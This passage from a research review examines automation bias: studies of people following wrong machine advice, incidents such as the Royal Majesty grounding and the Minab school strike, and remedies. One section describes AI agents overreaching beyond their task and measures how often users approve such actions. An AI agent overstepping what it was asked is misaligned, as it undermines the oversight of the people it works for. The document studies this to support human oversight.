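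The data support a narrower claim, because changing an answer is not necessarily an error. The rate of changed answers included both people who corrected a mistake on good advice and people who abandoned a right answer on bad advice, so a rate of 16 per cent does not clearly show better judgement than a rate of 25 per cent. However, a further analysis is consistent with the suggested interpretation, since among people who had done poorly in practice, those with more background in AI made better use of the advice.

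The participants' lack of skill is a bigger problem. With no time limit, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, while guessing would average 2.5. Most evidently could not do the task, so much of their reliance on wrong advice does not meet the contrary-evidence condition.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They counted it as automation bias when someone changed their answer to match a wrong AI recommendation. They used only the easier rounds, in which enough of the aircraft was visible to check. The cadets changed their answers in this way in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent), and the comparison group in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent).

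Those totals appear to include every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. For the rounds with wrong advice, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, roughly double the overall rates. Cadets erred about half as often as the public by either method.

The same study reported algorithm aversion in 229 of the cadets' 516 rounds (44.4 per cent) and 718 of the public's 1,592 (45.1 per cent), and concluded that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. That conclusion is doubtful because the count seems to include everyone who received correct advice and kept their answer, even if it was already correct. If half the advice was correct, the cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds, and the 229 make up 89 per cent of those. Cadets had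 identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, so the cadet and the AI probably agreed in most of the 229 rounds, and the real rate of aversion is unknown.

The practice scores also suggest that the groups may have differed because the cadets had better judgements of their own to set against bad advice. The public group got 52 per cent of the practice aircraft right, close to guessing. Kahn and colleagues favour a different explanation, military education and training with AI. The difference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The groups also differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets were mostly men who had volunteered in return for a small course credit. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove what caused the difference.

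### The same advice from a person

A person who follows a machine's wrong advice might have followed a colleague's just as readily. The behaviour would still fit the definition of automation bias, but the remedy might have little to do with machines. The aircraft surveys show little sign that people defer more to AI than to humans. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers most often for a thoroughly tested human analyst. An AI had more influence than a human only when both were still in training. The cadets responded almost identically to both, changing 6.5 per cent of answers for an AI and 6.1 per cent for a human. They sensibly gave more weight to testing, changing 8.5 per cent of answers for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for one in training.

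Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether 1,339 working teachers in Greece would treat a proposed mark differently if told it came from an AI. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers the work deserved 8, so the proposal was too harsh, and for others it deserved 2, so the proposal was too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and the other half that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own marks.

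When the proposal was too harsh, teachers' final marks were off by an average of 1.38 points if the proposal came from a colleague and 1.58 points if it came from an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22 per cent of the average error with a colleague's proposal. When the proposal was too lenient, the final marks were off by an average of 1.93 points with a colleague's proposal and 1.81 with an AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

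This counts against the idea that people defer to machines in general, because teachers gave extra weight to the AI's mark only when it was harsh. The estimate for lenient marks alone is imprecise. Its plausible range runs from 0.63 points in the teachers' favour to 0.41 against, which includes the 0.30 found for harsh marks. But Goulas and colleagues also tested whether the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks, and found that it did. With either label, teachers gave the proposed mark considerable weight, even though the list made the right one easy to work out. The effect of a wrong mark labelled as a colleague's was several times larger than the additional effect of labelling it as an AI's.

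Goulas and colleagues' explanation is less secure. They attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief that the strict AI was competent, but also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases. Teachers gave these ratings after marking, so some may have been justifying the marks they had already given.

In Klingbeil's trust game, by contrast, advice labelled as an AI's swayed many players and advice labelled as a human expert's did not. Whether the machine label matters seems to depend on the task, the kind of advice and the human alternative, so no single figure for "deference to AI" would apply to all of these experiments.

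### Expertise and time pressure

Knowledge of the subject usually helps. The senior radiologists resisted false suggestions better than their juniors in both imaging experiments. Among the pathologists, each step up a four-level experience scale reduced reliance on the AI by about 0.06, or about 0.18 between the least and most experienced, where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure. This measure does not distinguish good advice from bad, so an experienced pathologist might also reject more estimates that would have helped.

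*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern across experiments on AI systems that explain their output. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The survey suggests that much of the bias came from participants who had no reason to review the advice properly. But experts and online workers differ in knowledge as well as motivation, and this comparison cannot separate their effects.

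Familiarity with AI has less consistent effects. The cadets knew more about AI than the public and followed bad advice less often. But in Greece, the AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers were uncertain, so the result gives reason to doubt that technical confidence protects people but doesn't prove that it harms them.

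There is less evidence on time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathologists a ten-second limit on half of the images. The pathologists abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one in 19 of 280 cases with the limit and 19 of 280 without it, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect on frequency. Their estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it. Across all cases, the weight they gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both shortened the time and hid more of the aircraft, so either change could have been the cause.

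### Why the rates cannot be compared

Skitka's students and the West Point cadets followed wrong advice at about the same rate. The students followed an average of 3.92 wrong instructions in a session of about 100 events, or about 4 per cent, and the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds. The students also followed 65 per cent of the aid's wrong instructions, but that figure leaves out the events in which the aid was right, so comparing it with the cadets' 3.9 per cent would make the cadets seem far more careful than the students.

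| Experiment | Published or implied rate | What the rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka's flight task | 65% | Wrong instructions |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers | 80% | Mammograms with a wrong suggestion |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 7% | All estimates made with AI |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | 3.9% | Apparently all easier rounds with AI advice |
| The same cadets, from a statistical model | 8.3% | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice |

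As in the insurance example, a rate based on all cases depends on how often the machine is wrong. A rate based only on cases where the advice was wrong avoids this problem, but it still depends on how hard the errors were to see. Beck's workers would have looked more careful if every planted error had been a misprint than if every one had broken a definition.

Researchers also disagree about which responses to count. The 80 per cent figure for inexperienced radiologists includes every wrong rating of a mammogram for which the AI suggested the wrong category, even if the reader chose a different wrong category. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts only answers that match the AI's error. The pathology and aircraft experiments are stricter still, counting a response only if the person first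 answered correctly and then changed the answer. This requirement largely excludes the weak form of the bias, which Dratsch's readers could show but the cadets could not.

Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable. The cadets and the public faced the same aircraft, and both groups of Greek teachers saw the same exercises, so the differences between the groups do not depend on how hard the researchers made the task.

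### Low stakes, planted errors and students

The participants had little at stake. Beck's workers earned £1.95, and the Greek teachers' reward was a 50-cent donation to charity. People might check more carefully if a patient's treatment or an aircrew's lives depended on it, in which case these experiments exaggerate the problem. Beck's bonus did not improve accuracy, but it was only a one-in-ten chance of 75 pence, so this is weak evidence that higher stakes wouldn't help. High stakes could also make people defer more if they fear blame for overruling the machine, as the example of NarxCare suggests. No participant in these experiments risked such blame.

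Researchers who planted errors knew exactly when the machine was wrong, but they had to plant many to get enough data. The AI was wrong for 30 per cent of the mammograms that followed the training set, for four of the seven emissions tables and for about half the aircraft. Hospitals and armies would not knowingly buy a system that was wrong so often. Since operators check reliable machines less, those using a system that seldom errs might follow a larger share of its wrong advice than any in the table. This objection applies only partly to the pathology experiment, because its AI made its own mistakes, but that AI was also often wrong because the images were unlike those it had learned from.

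Experiments with students and online workers have a different limitation. Many of these participants could not do the task well unaided, so their errors reflect both automation bias and lack of knowledge. The cadets were the most similar to military operators, but they were identifying still pictures for course credit. Unlike Patriot crews, they had not spent years with one system under instructors who told them to trust it.

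Nearly all of these people also worked alone, with one screen and one source of advice. Experiments on people working alone cannot reproduce an error like the one made by Rogers's adviser, who relied on a colleague, or show how often a second person would have caught it.

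## Evidence from ships, cars and military targeting systems in use

At 22:25 on 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was killed or injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The chief officer had stood watch on the ship's bridge for 30 of the previous 36 months, and knew the ship better than most people in experiments know the machines they use. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes one of the clearest omission errors on record.

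### A silent failure on the Royal Majesty

The ship had left Bermuda for Boston at noon the day before. About 52 minutes later, the cable from its GPS antenna began to separate at a connection. Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The estimate did not allow for wind and current, which pushed the ship steadily west-south-west.

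The receiver chirped for one second and displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR", which meant it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. But the characters were small, the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected it to a louder alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark, so it kept steering by the estimates. The map at the main console showed the ship on its planned track.

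To detect bad position data, the autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, based on the same compass and speed readings, the two positions agreed and the alarm stayed silent. The comparison was no longer an independent check, a problem much like that of the Patriot crew's second IFF query.

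The officers could have checked the GPS against Loran-C, a separate system that used radio stations on land. Loran-C showed the correct position when the ship grounded, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned earlier. The second officer did not compare the two because he regarded Loran-C as a backup. The chief officer testified that he had compared them at 17:00 and 18:00 and found a difference of about one mile. His account is hard to believe, because the ship was probably more than ten miles off its track by then, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

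The chief officer expected to pass a buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes that evening, and a radar echo appeared at about the right time and place. He could not see the buoy in the glare of the setting sun, but he accepted the echo because it matched the GPS and the map. The echo probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles to the west.

The second officer took over at 20:00. He never saw the next buoy, but when the captain asked about it, he said he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that the radar had perhaps missed the buoy. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, then blue and white water straight ahead. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the correct lane could not normally see. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing. He had set his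 radar to six miles, and the 12-mile setting would have shown him the island.

Two other safeguards failed because of how the crew used them. Someone had left the depth alarm at zero, the setting for harbours, instead of the usual three metres. At three metres it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The captain had ordered his officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS, so the paper chart repeated the GPS error.

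The NTSB listed the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge system among the probable causes. It also listed poor training by the cruise line, faults in the system's design and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. It concluded that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display", and suggested that three and a half years of reliable GPS had led them to believe they didn't need a second source of position data.

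This fits the definition of automation bias better than the loss of Flight 655 or the Patriot shootdowns. Evidence that the machine was wrong was available for more than a day, and nobody was under attack. The crew's failure to notice the letters on the receiver or consult Loran-C was the weak form of the bias. The second officer came closer to the strong form, since he continued to trust the map even though he knew the buoy was missing and had heard the lookouts. His false answer to the captain complicates the case, because automation bias might explain why he was not worried about the buoy but does not excuse the lie.

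The ship's earlier GPS failures also offer a rough comparison. Reception had failed briefly before, usually when something blocked the antenna's view of the satellites. The map jumped about and the position alarm usually sounded, and the officers changed the autopilot's mode until the signal returned. They could therefore deal with a faulty GPS when an alarm alerted them, but on this voyage they had no alarm and took its absence to mean that the GPS was working.

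### Drivers and Autopilot

The NTSB criticised the cruise line for relying on a few weeks of on-the-job training, but car drivers usually get less. Kahn and colleagues note in their study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that new driver-assistance features may arrive as a software update with written notes, and that drivers don't have to pass a test to use them.

Tesla's Autopilot can steer the car and control its speed, but the driver must keep supervising. In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. A few weeks earlier, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, had tested the system and written in an email that he "got so comfortable under Autopilot" that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls. McNeill presumably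 knew the system's limits, so ignorance cannot fully explain his inattention.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, later examined nearly 1,000 crashes. According to the passages that Kahn and colleagues quote, it found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse of the system played an apparent role", and concluded that the design of Tesla's Autopilot "was not sufficient to maintain drivers' engagement". Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023 and added more prominent alerts through a software update. NHTSA opened a new investigation the following April, partly to examine that update.

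A driver who stops watching the road shows automation complacency. If the car then fails to react to a trailer that the driver could have seen, the driver also makes an omission error. But the driver in the 2016 crash relied on the car's steering while ignoring its warnings, a combination that a general trust in machines would not predict. He might have found the alerts a nuisance after many uneventful miles, but the published summary of the crash is not enough to confirm this.

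The 13 fatal crashes are also not enough to establish how much Autopilot increased inattention, or whether it made driving more dangerous overall. Drivers look at their phones in ordinary cars too. To estimate these effects, researchers would need to know how far people drove with Autopilot on, how often they took over in time, and how often similar drivers crashed on similar roads without it.

### How long people reviewed Lavender's targets

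Outsiders often cannot establish even how long people looked at a military targeting recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that hurried approvals of Lavender's targets were not automation bias, but their argument relies on reports that Israeli analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target.

In their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues question the reports about Lavender. They cite a later 2024 article and write that the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. They make this point in a footnote and describe the wider controversy as beyond the scope of their paper, so it gives reason to doubt the reports but does not refute them.

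Their account does not make Lavender a clear case of automation bias either. If commanders knowingly accepted a certain rate of error, they may have made a terrible choice, but they did not overestimate the software's reliability.

The length of a review does not settle the matter by itself. One analyst might need only seconds to confirm a target that colleagues had already investigated, while another might spend an hour reading material from a single mistaken source. Investigators would also need to know what each reviewer could see and whether the reviewer was free to delay or refuse.

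### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

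US forces were using the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March that Maven combined satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and suggested how to do it. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

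US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The first figure averages one target every 86 seconds. That rate gives an idea of how much checking the campaign required, but not of how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many people could work at once and they could have prepared targets before the war.

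Most of what is publicly known about the cause of the Minab school strike comes from unnamed officials. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two who said a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. In July, three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

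*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, summarises CNN's report more fully. The intended target was an Iranian Revolutionary Guards base beside the school. Satellite images from 2013 showed the two on the same site, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Images from December 2025 showed people playing in the schoolyard. Under pressure from the Pentagon to supply targets quickly, analysts updated the information on missile launchers and aircraft first. When the war began, the entries for many lower-priority targets were still out of date, some by ten years.

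An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the military's systems did not share it, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

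Maven's role is the most disputed. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly listed reliance on Maven as one contributing factor, alongside outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. The headline overstates that reported finding. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. A human decision would be compatible with automation bias, which is a bias in how people use automated advice.

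The Pentagon had published no findings as of 26 November, according to O'Connor. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the results of its inquiry. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), from an outlet strongly critical of the war, reported a plan to withhold the results until after the midterm elections of 3 November.

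If the officials' accounts are accurate, the reviewers and the senior officers made different kinds of error. Reviewers who saw only the old entry had no evidence against it and no access to the analyst's note. The senior officers did have a reason to check, but they reportedly ignored warnings from the targeting platform. Disregarding a machine's alert is almost the reverse of automation bias, and their reported motive was haste rather than faith in the system.

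Automation bias could still have contributed if someone who could have looked at the newer images or followed up the warning instead accepted Maven's recommendation because they trusted it. The phrase "reliance on Maven" may refer to something like this, or it may mean only that the military had replaced people with software and left too few to check. The public accounts do not identify who relied on Maven or what that person saw.

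### Supervising AI agents

Civilian workers now face a similar problem of volume when they supervise AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions for a user, such as editing files or sending messages. Many agents ask permission before certain actions. The user is supposed to refuse if the agent tries to do more than the task requires, which researchers call overreach.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) measured how often people approved an AI agent's overreaching actions when asked. Participants approved 96 of 238 (40 per cent) in the human-in-the-loop condition, 142 of 308 (46 per cent) in a condition labelled "AUTO", and 133 of 199 (67 per cent) in the condition with user-written policies. The rate in the last condition remained higher after the researchers adjusted for which actions people saw and in what order. But they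 had not planned this analysis in advance, so the difference between the groups needs confirmation.

These figures have the right denominator for measuring over-reliance, because they count only requests that people should have refused. They do not show whether automation bias caused each approval. Some participants may have trusted the agent, while others may not have understood the request or cared about a test task.

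Professionals' reports of their own habits are weaker evidence of behaviour, but they come from real work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that some software practitioners set limits for agents beforehand, some watched them work, and some reviewed the results. They adjusted their supervision according to the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time available. According to the study, repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

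Other recent publications offer expert opinion instead of measurements. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users must pursue their own goals while judging the accuracy, safety and consequences of each step, and that official guidance rarely considers whether they can realistically do this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that as agents' chains of actions grow longer, it becomes "impossible for humans to approve each action". Both claims are plausible and consistent with the approval rates, but neither publication measures how often automation bias occurs. If humans cannot approve every action, many of the errors they miss would also fall outside the definition of automation bias, for the same reason as Lavender approvals made without time to verify.

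### Missing denominators and hindsight

Accident files cannot show how often operators follow wrong automated advice. Suppose that regulators have files on 20 accidents in which operators followed wrong advice, and that following such advice always causes an accident. The files would be the same whether the systems gave wrong advice 25 times, and operators followed it 80 per cent of the time, or 2,000 times, and operators followed it 1 per cent of the time.

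When reliance on automation succeeds, no accident report records it. According to The Washington Institute, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads US Air Force special operations, credited AI with cutting the time needed to get intelligence to aircraft over Iran from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Some crews may have survived because they acted on a correct warning without checking it. Conley had an interest in praising the system, and the article gives no count of aircraft saved. But a fair assessment of reliance on AI in the war would have to include such cases as well as Minab.

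Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". He argued that a military cannot tell whether AI is making its operations better or worse unless it assesses their effects. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, but there is no public figure for how many of them were mistakes, or for how many bad recommendations people rejected before a strike. One disastrous error therefore cannot show how often Maven or the people using it are wrong.

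Investigators also judge with hindsight. Because they know the Royal Majesty was heading for a shoal, every light and missing buoy looks to them like a warning, but the second officer encountered them one at a time on a calm voyage. Hawley made the same objection when the Army blamed the Patriot director for not stopping the missile.

Standards that existed before the accident help to limit this bias. The captain's standing orders required officers to report a buoy they could not find, and good seamanship already called for more than one source of position. The NTSB could therefore criticise the second officer without assuming that he should have foreseen the grounding. In Minab, the reported warnings also predated the strike, which makes them better evidence than doubts recalled afterwards. But many other targets had outdated entries too, so the warnings gave officers a reason to recheck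 them all without indicating that this one was a school.

AI agents may eventually provide better field data, because software can record every request, the user's answer and how long the user took to give it. Companies could count refusals as well as approvals, including on days when nothing went wrong. They would still need someone to decide which requests were overreach, preferably without knowing what the user chose or what happened next.

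## What reduces automation bias

The second officer of the Royal Majesty could have read the Loran-C receiver and discovered that his ship was off course. Most remedies for automation bias are meant to encourage that kind of check. Some give the operator a stronger reason to check, some make checking easier, and some require the operator to form an opinion before seeing the machine's output.

A remedy can also make people so suspicious that they reject good advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how people use AI, therefore recommends measuring both how well they catch the AI's errors and how well they leave correct output alone. Many tests of remedies counted only the errors.

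### Accountability for accuracy

People who expect to have to justify a decision tend to examine the evidence more carefully and question their own reasoning. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an early experiment by Skitka's group in which people accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors. People accountable only for tracking, a separate part of the task, made more errors, as did people not accountable for anything. People therefore seem to put more effort into whatever they have to answer for, rather than becoming more careful in general.

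Researchers also told professional pilots that they would be accountable, but this hardly changed their performance. Pilots may already feel responsible for the aircraft, so a reminder adds little. This remedy will probably help trained staff less than the earlier experiment suggests.

Many organisations hold people accountable for disagreeing with the machine rather than for accuracy. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if staff must write a long justification when they depart from a recommendation but none when they accept it, accepting becomes the default and disagreeing takes more work. Such a rule might lead staff to reject less good advice, but it would probably also lead them to follow more bad advice. To hold staff accountable for accuracy, someone has to examine a sample of both accepted and rejected recommendations and establish which decisions were right. An insurer can do that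 with an audit, but the US military has published no figures on how often such decisions were right in its strikes on Iran.

### Training on the system's failures

An operator who has seen a system fail knows that it can fail, and may recognise the next failure. The medical article *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training doctors with simulations in which the AI gives deliberately wrong advice. Doctors would also practise assessing the patient themselves before consulting the AI, and pausing when its output conflicts with their bedside findings. The article reports no test of this proposal.

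A 2025 study by Beck and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that exposure to errors reduces automation bias. Workers who began a session with three wrong proposals treated later proposals no differently from workers who began with three correct ones. Exposure to errors may help only people who recognise them as errors. If so, trainers would have to reveal each failure and explain how the trainee could have spotted it.

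The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but they differed from the public in too many ways for the comparison to show that training was the reason. The Army also began teaching Patriot crews to question the system's classifications, but it changed other things at the same time.

Training of this kind can distort people's expectations. Instructors have to include many failures to make a short course worthwhile, and a trainee who sees the system fail in every third exercise may later reject good advice from a system that fails once in a thousand cases. Teaching the specific circumstances in which a system fails should do less harm. A Patriot operator who knew that a descending friendly aircraft with a broken transponder could look like an anti-radiation missile would have had reason to doubt that symbol, but not every ballistic missile alarm.

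### A judgement before the advice

Requiring people to give their own answer before they see the machine's makes them look at the evidence. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. The idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

The best-known test on AI advice is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021), an experiment with 199 people that compared three forcing designs with two simple kinds of explanation and with no AI. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the forcing designs than with the explanations. On average, the forcing designs gave less help to people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who probably needed it most.

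Forcing designs do not always reduce automation bias. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people received AI recommendations while judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

Most experiments that measure appropriate reliance already include prior commitment, because they record a person's own answer before showing the advice. The errors they measure therefore occur despite this remedy. In the aircraft survey, members of the public answered first but still switched to the AI's recommendation in nearly a fifth of the easier rounds where it was wrong. Prior commitment should work best against the weak form of automation bias, but it cannot stop people from looking at the evidence and then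 deferring to the advice anyway.

Having people decide before they see the aid's advice also has drawbacks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that in earlier research, the designs that most reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome. Someone who judges every case unaided also saves little time from the aid. And people who have already committed to an answer may defend it against good advice. The 2021 experiment focused on wrongly accepted suggestions, so its main result does not show how large that effect is.

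### Displays of confidence and raw data

A display of the machine's confidence could help operators choose which recommendations to check when they can't check them all, but only if the machine is less confident when it is wrong. In the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, people's confidence became a better guide to which answers were right once the model's wording matched its internal probability. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers that contained a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the phrasing. A user who had learned to check only answers that expressed doubt would be less likely to catch a mistake the machine made confidently.

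Showing the underlying data lets the operator compare it with the recommendation. Skitka's written scenarios suggest that people use a gauge that conflicts with the recommendation when it is in front of them. In the 2026 used-car experiment, however, people with the fullest display rejected less of the correct advice but seemed no better at telling it from wrong advice. That display also included explanations, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the data.

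After the loss of Flight 655, Fogarty and Crowe suggested that the large screens show an aircraft's altitude and the word "ascending" or "descending". The computer would then have compared successive altitudes for the officers, and the screen would have shown that the plane was ascending, contrary to the shouted report of a descent. But Rogers kept his large screen on the gunboats, so he might still have missed the word.

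The Navy later set up a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, to study how crews make decisions in such conditions and to develop training and displays for them. The programme's existence does not show that the Navy added the word Crowe proposed to its ships' screens. Nobody in 1988 tested the new display by giving it to some crews and the old one to others, then having both hear a false report of a descent.

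### Explanations

Explanations often make an AI's recommendations more persuasive, when they should expose the poor reasoning behind bad ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. People were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

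One reason may be that people give a machine's reasoning too much credit. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which 84 students read identical reasoning and judged it more objective and rational when they thought it came from a computer system rather than a human adviser.

Explanations help when they make an AI's answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if verifying the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. If an AI reports that a company has paid the same invoice twice and points to the two payments, an accountant can check the claim in seconds. If it reports that a borrower is risky and lists the weights it gave to 20 factors, a loan officer has to assess the borrower from scratch to know whether the conclusion is right. Most officers will accept or ignore the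 list instead.

Some tests use a measure that could miss such a benefit. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. Explanations could lead people to reject more bad recommendations and accept more good ones without changing that rate.

### Reflection machines and defeaters

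Jovchevski and colleagues favour two designs that add what they call epistemic friction, meaning obstacles that make people think before accepting a machine's output. One is the reflection machine, which Haselager and colleagues proposed for medicine in 2024. It shows the user questions about a recommendation, such as why the system made it, whether another interpretation is possible and what the system may have missed. It may also flag an unusual patient or inconsistent data.

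People might defer to the reflection machine too. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that this risk is small because the machine gives people questions instead of answers. But the choice of questions also conveys information. A doctor who is asked about a patient's smoking will infer that smoking matters, and may make an omission error by assuming that anything the questions leave out is in order.

Jovchevski and colleagues also acknowledge that a reflection machine takes time to use, so it would not suit decisions made in seconds. They add that users may start to answer its questions routinely, and that over long use a person and a conversational system may adapt to each other until the questions are no longer challenging. Varying the questions and responding to the substance of each answer might delay this.

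The other design is the defeater, a signal built into the system that a particular output may be wrong. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman set out the idea in 2025. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data behind the output. The small letters on the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver did this by indicating that the position was only an estimate, but nobody noticed them. A rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different conclusion. For example, a medical system that diagnoses one condition might also display the laboratory results that fit another. Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias, because they show the operator the contrary evidence.

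Defeaters have the same problem with base rates as the Patriot's alarms. Suppose an aid answers 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a defeater appears with 40 of its 50 errors but also with 95 of its correct answers. Of the 135 defeaters, 95 would be false alarms, or about 70 per cent.

| Operator's response to a defeater | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Correct decisions in 1,000 |
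|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Always rejects the answer | 40 | 95 | 895 |
| Examines the case, usually judging well | 30 | 10 | 970 |

An operator who followed the defeaters would do worse than one who ignored them. They help only an operator who examines the cases they flag, though that would mean examining 135 cases instead of 1,000. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that too many defeaters could overload operators or lead them to dismiss defeaters as a formality.

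They report no experiment of their own on either design. They cite research suggesting that reflection can improve people's critical abilities, and projects exploring it in medicine and in face recognition for public safety. Experiments are still needed to establish whether either design makes people follow wrong advice less often without making them reject correct advice more often. The forcing designs failed in the psychiatric experiment, which is a reason for caution because a reflection machine depends on the same willingness to think.

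### The moral case against deference

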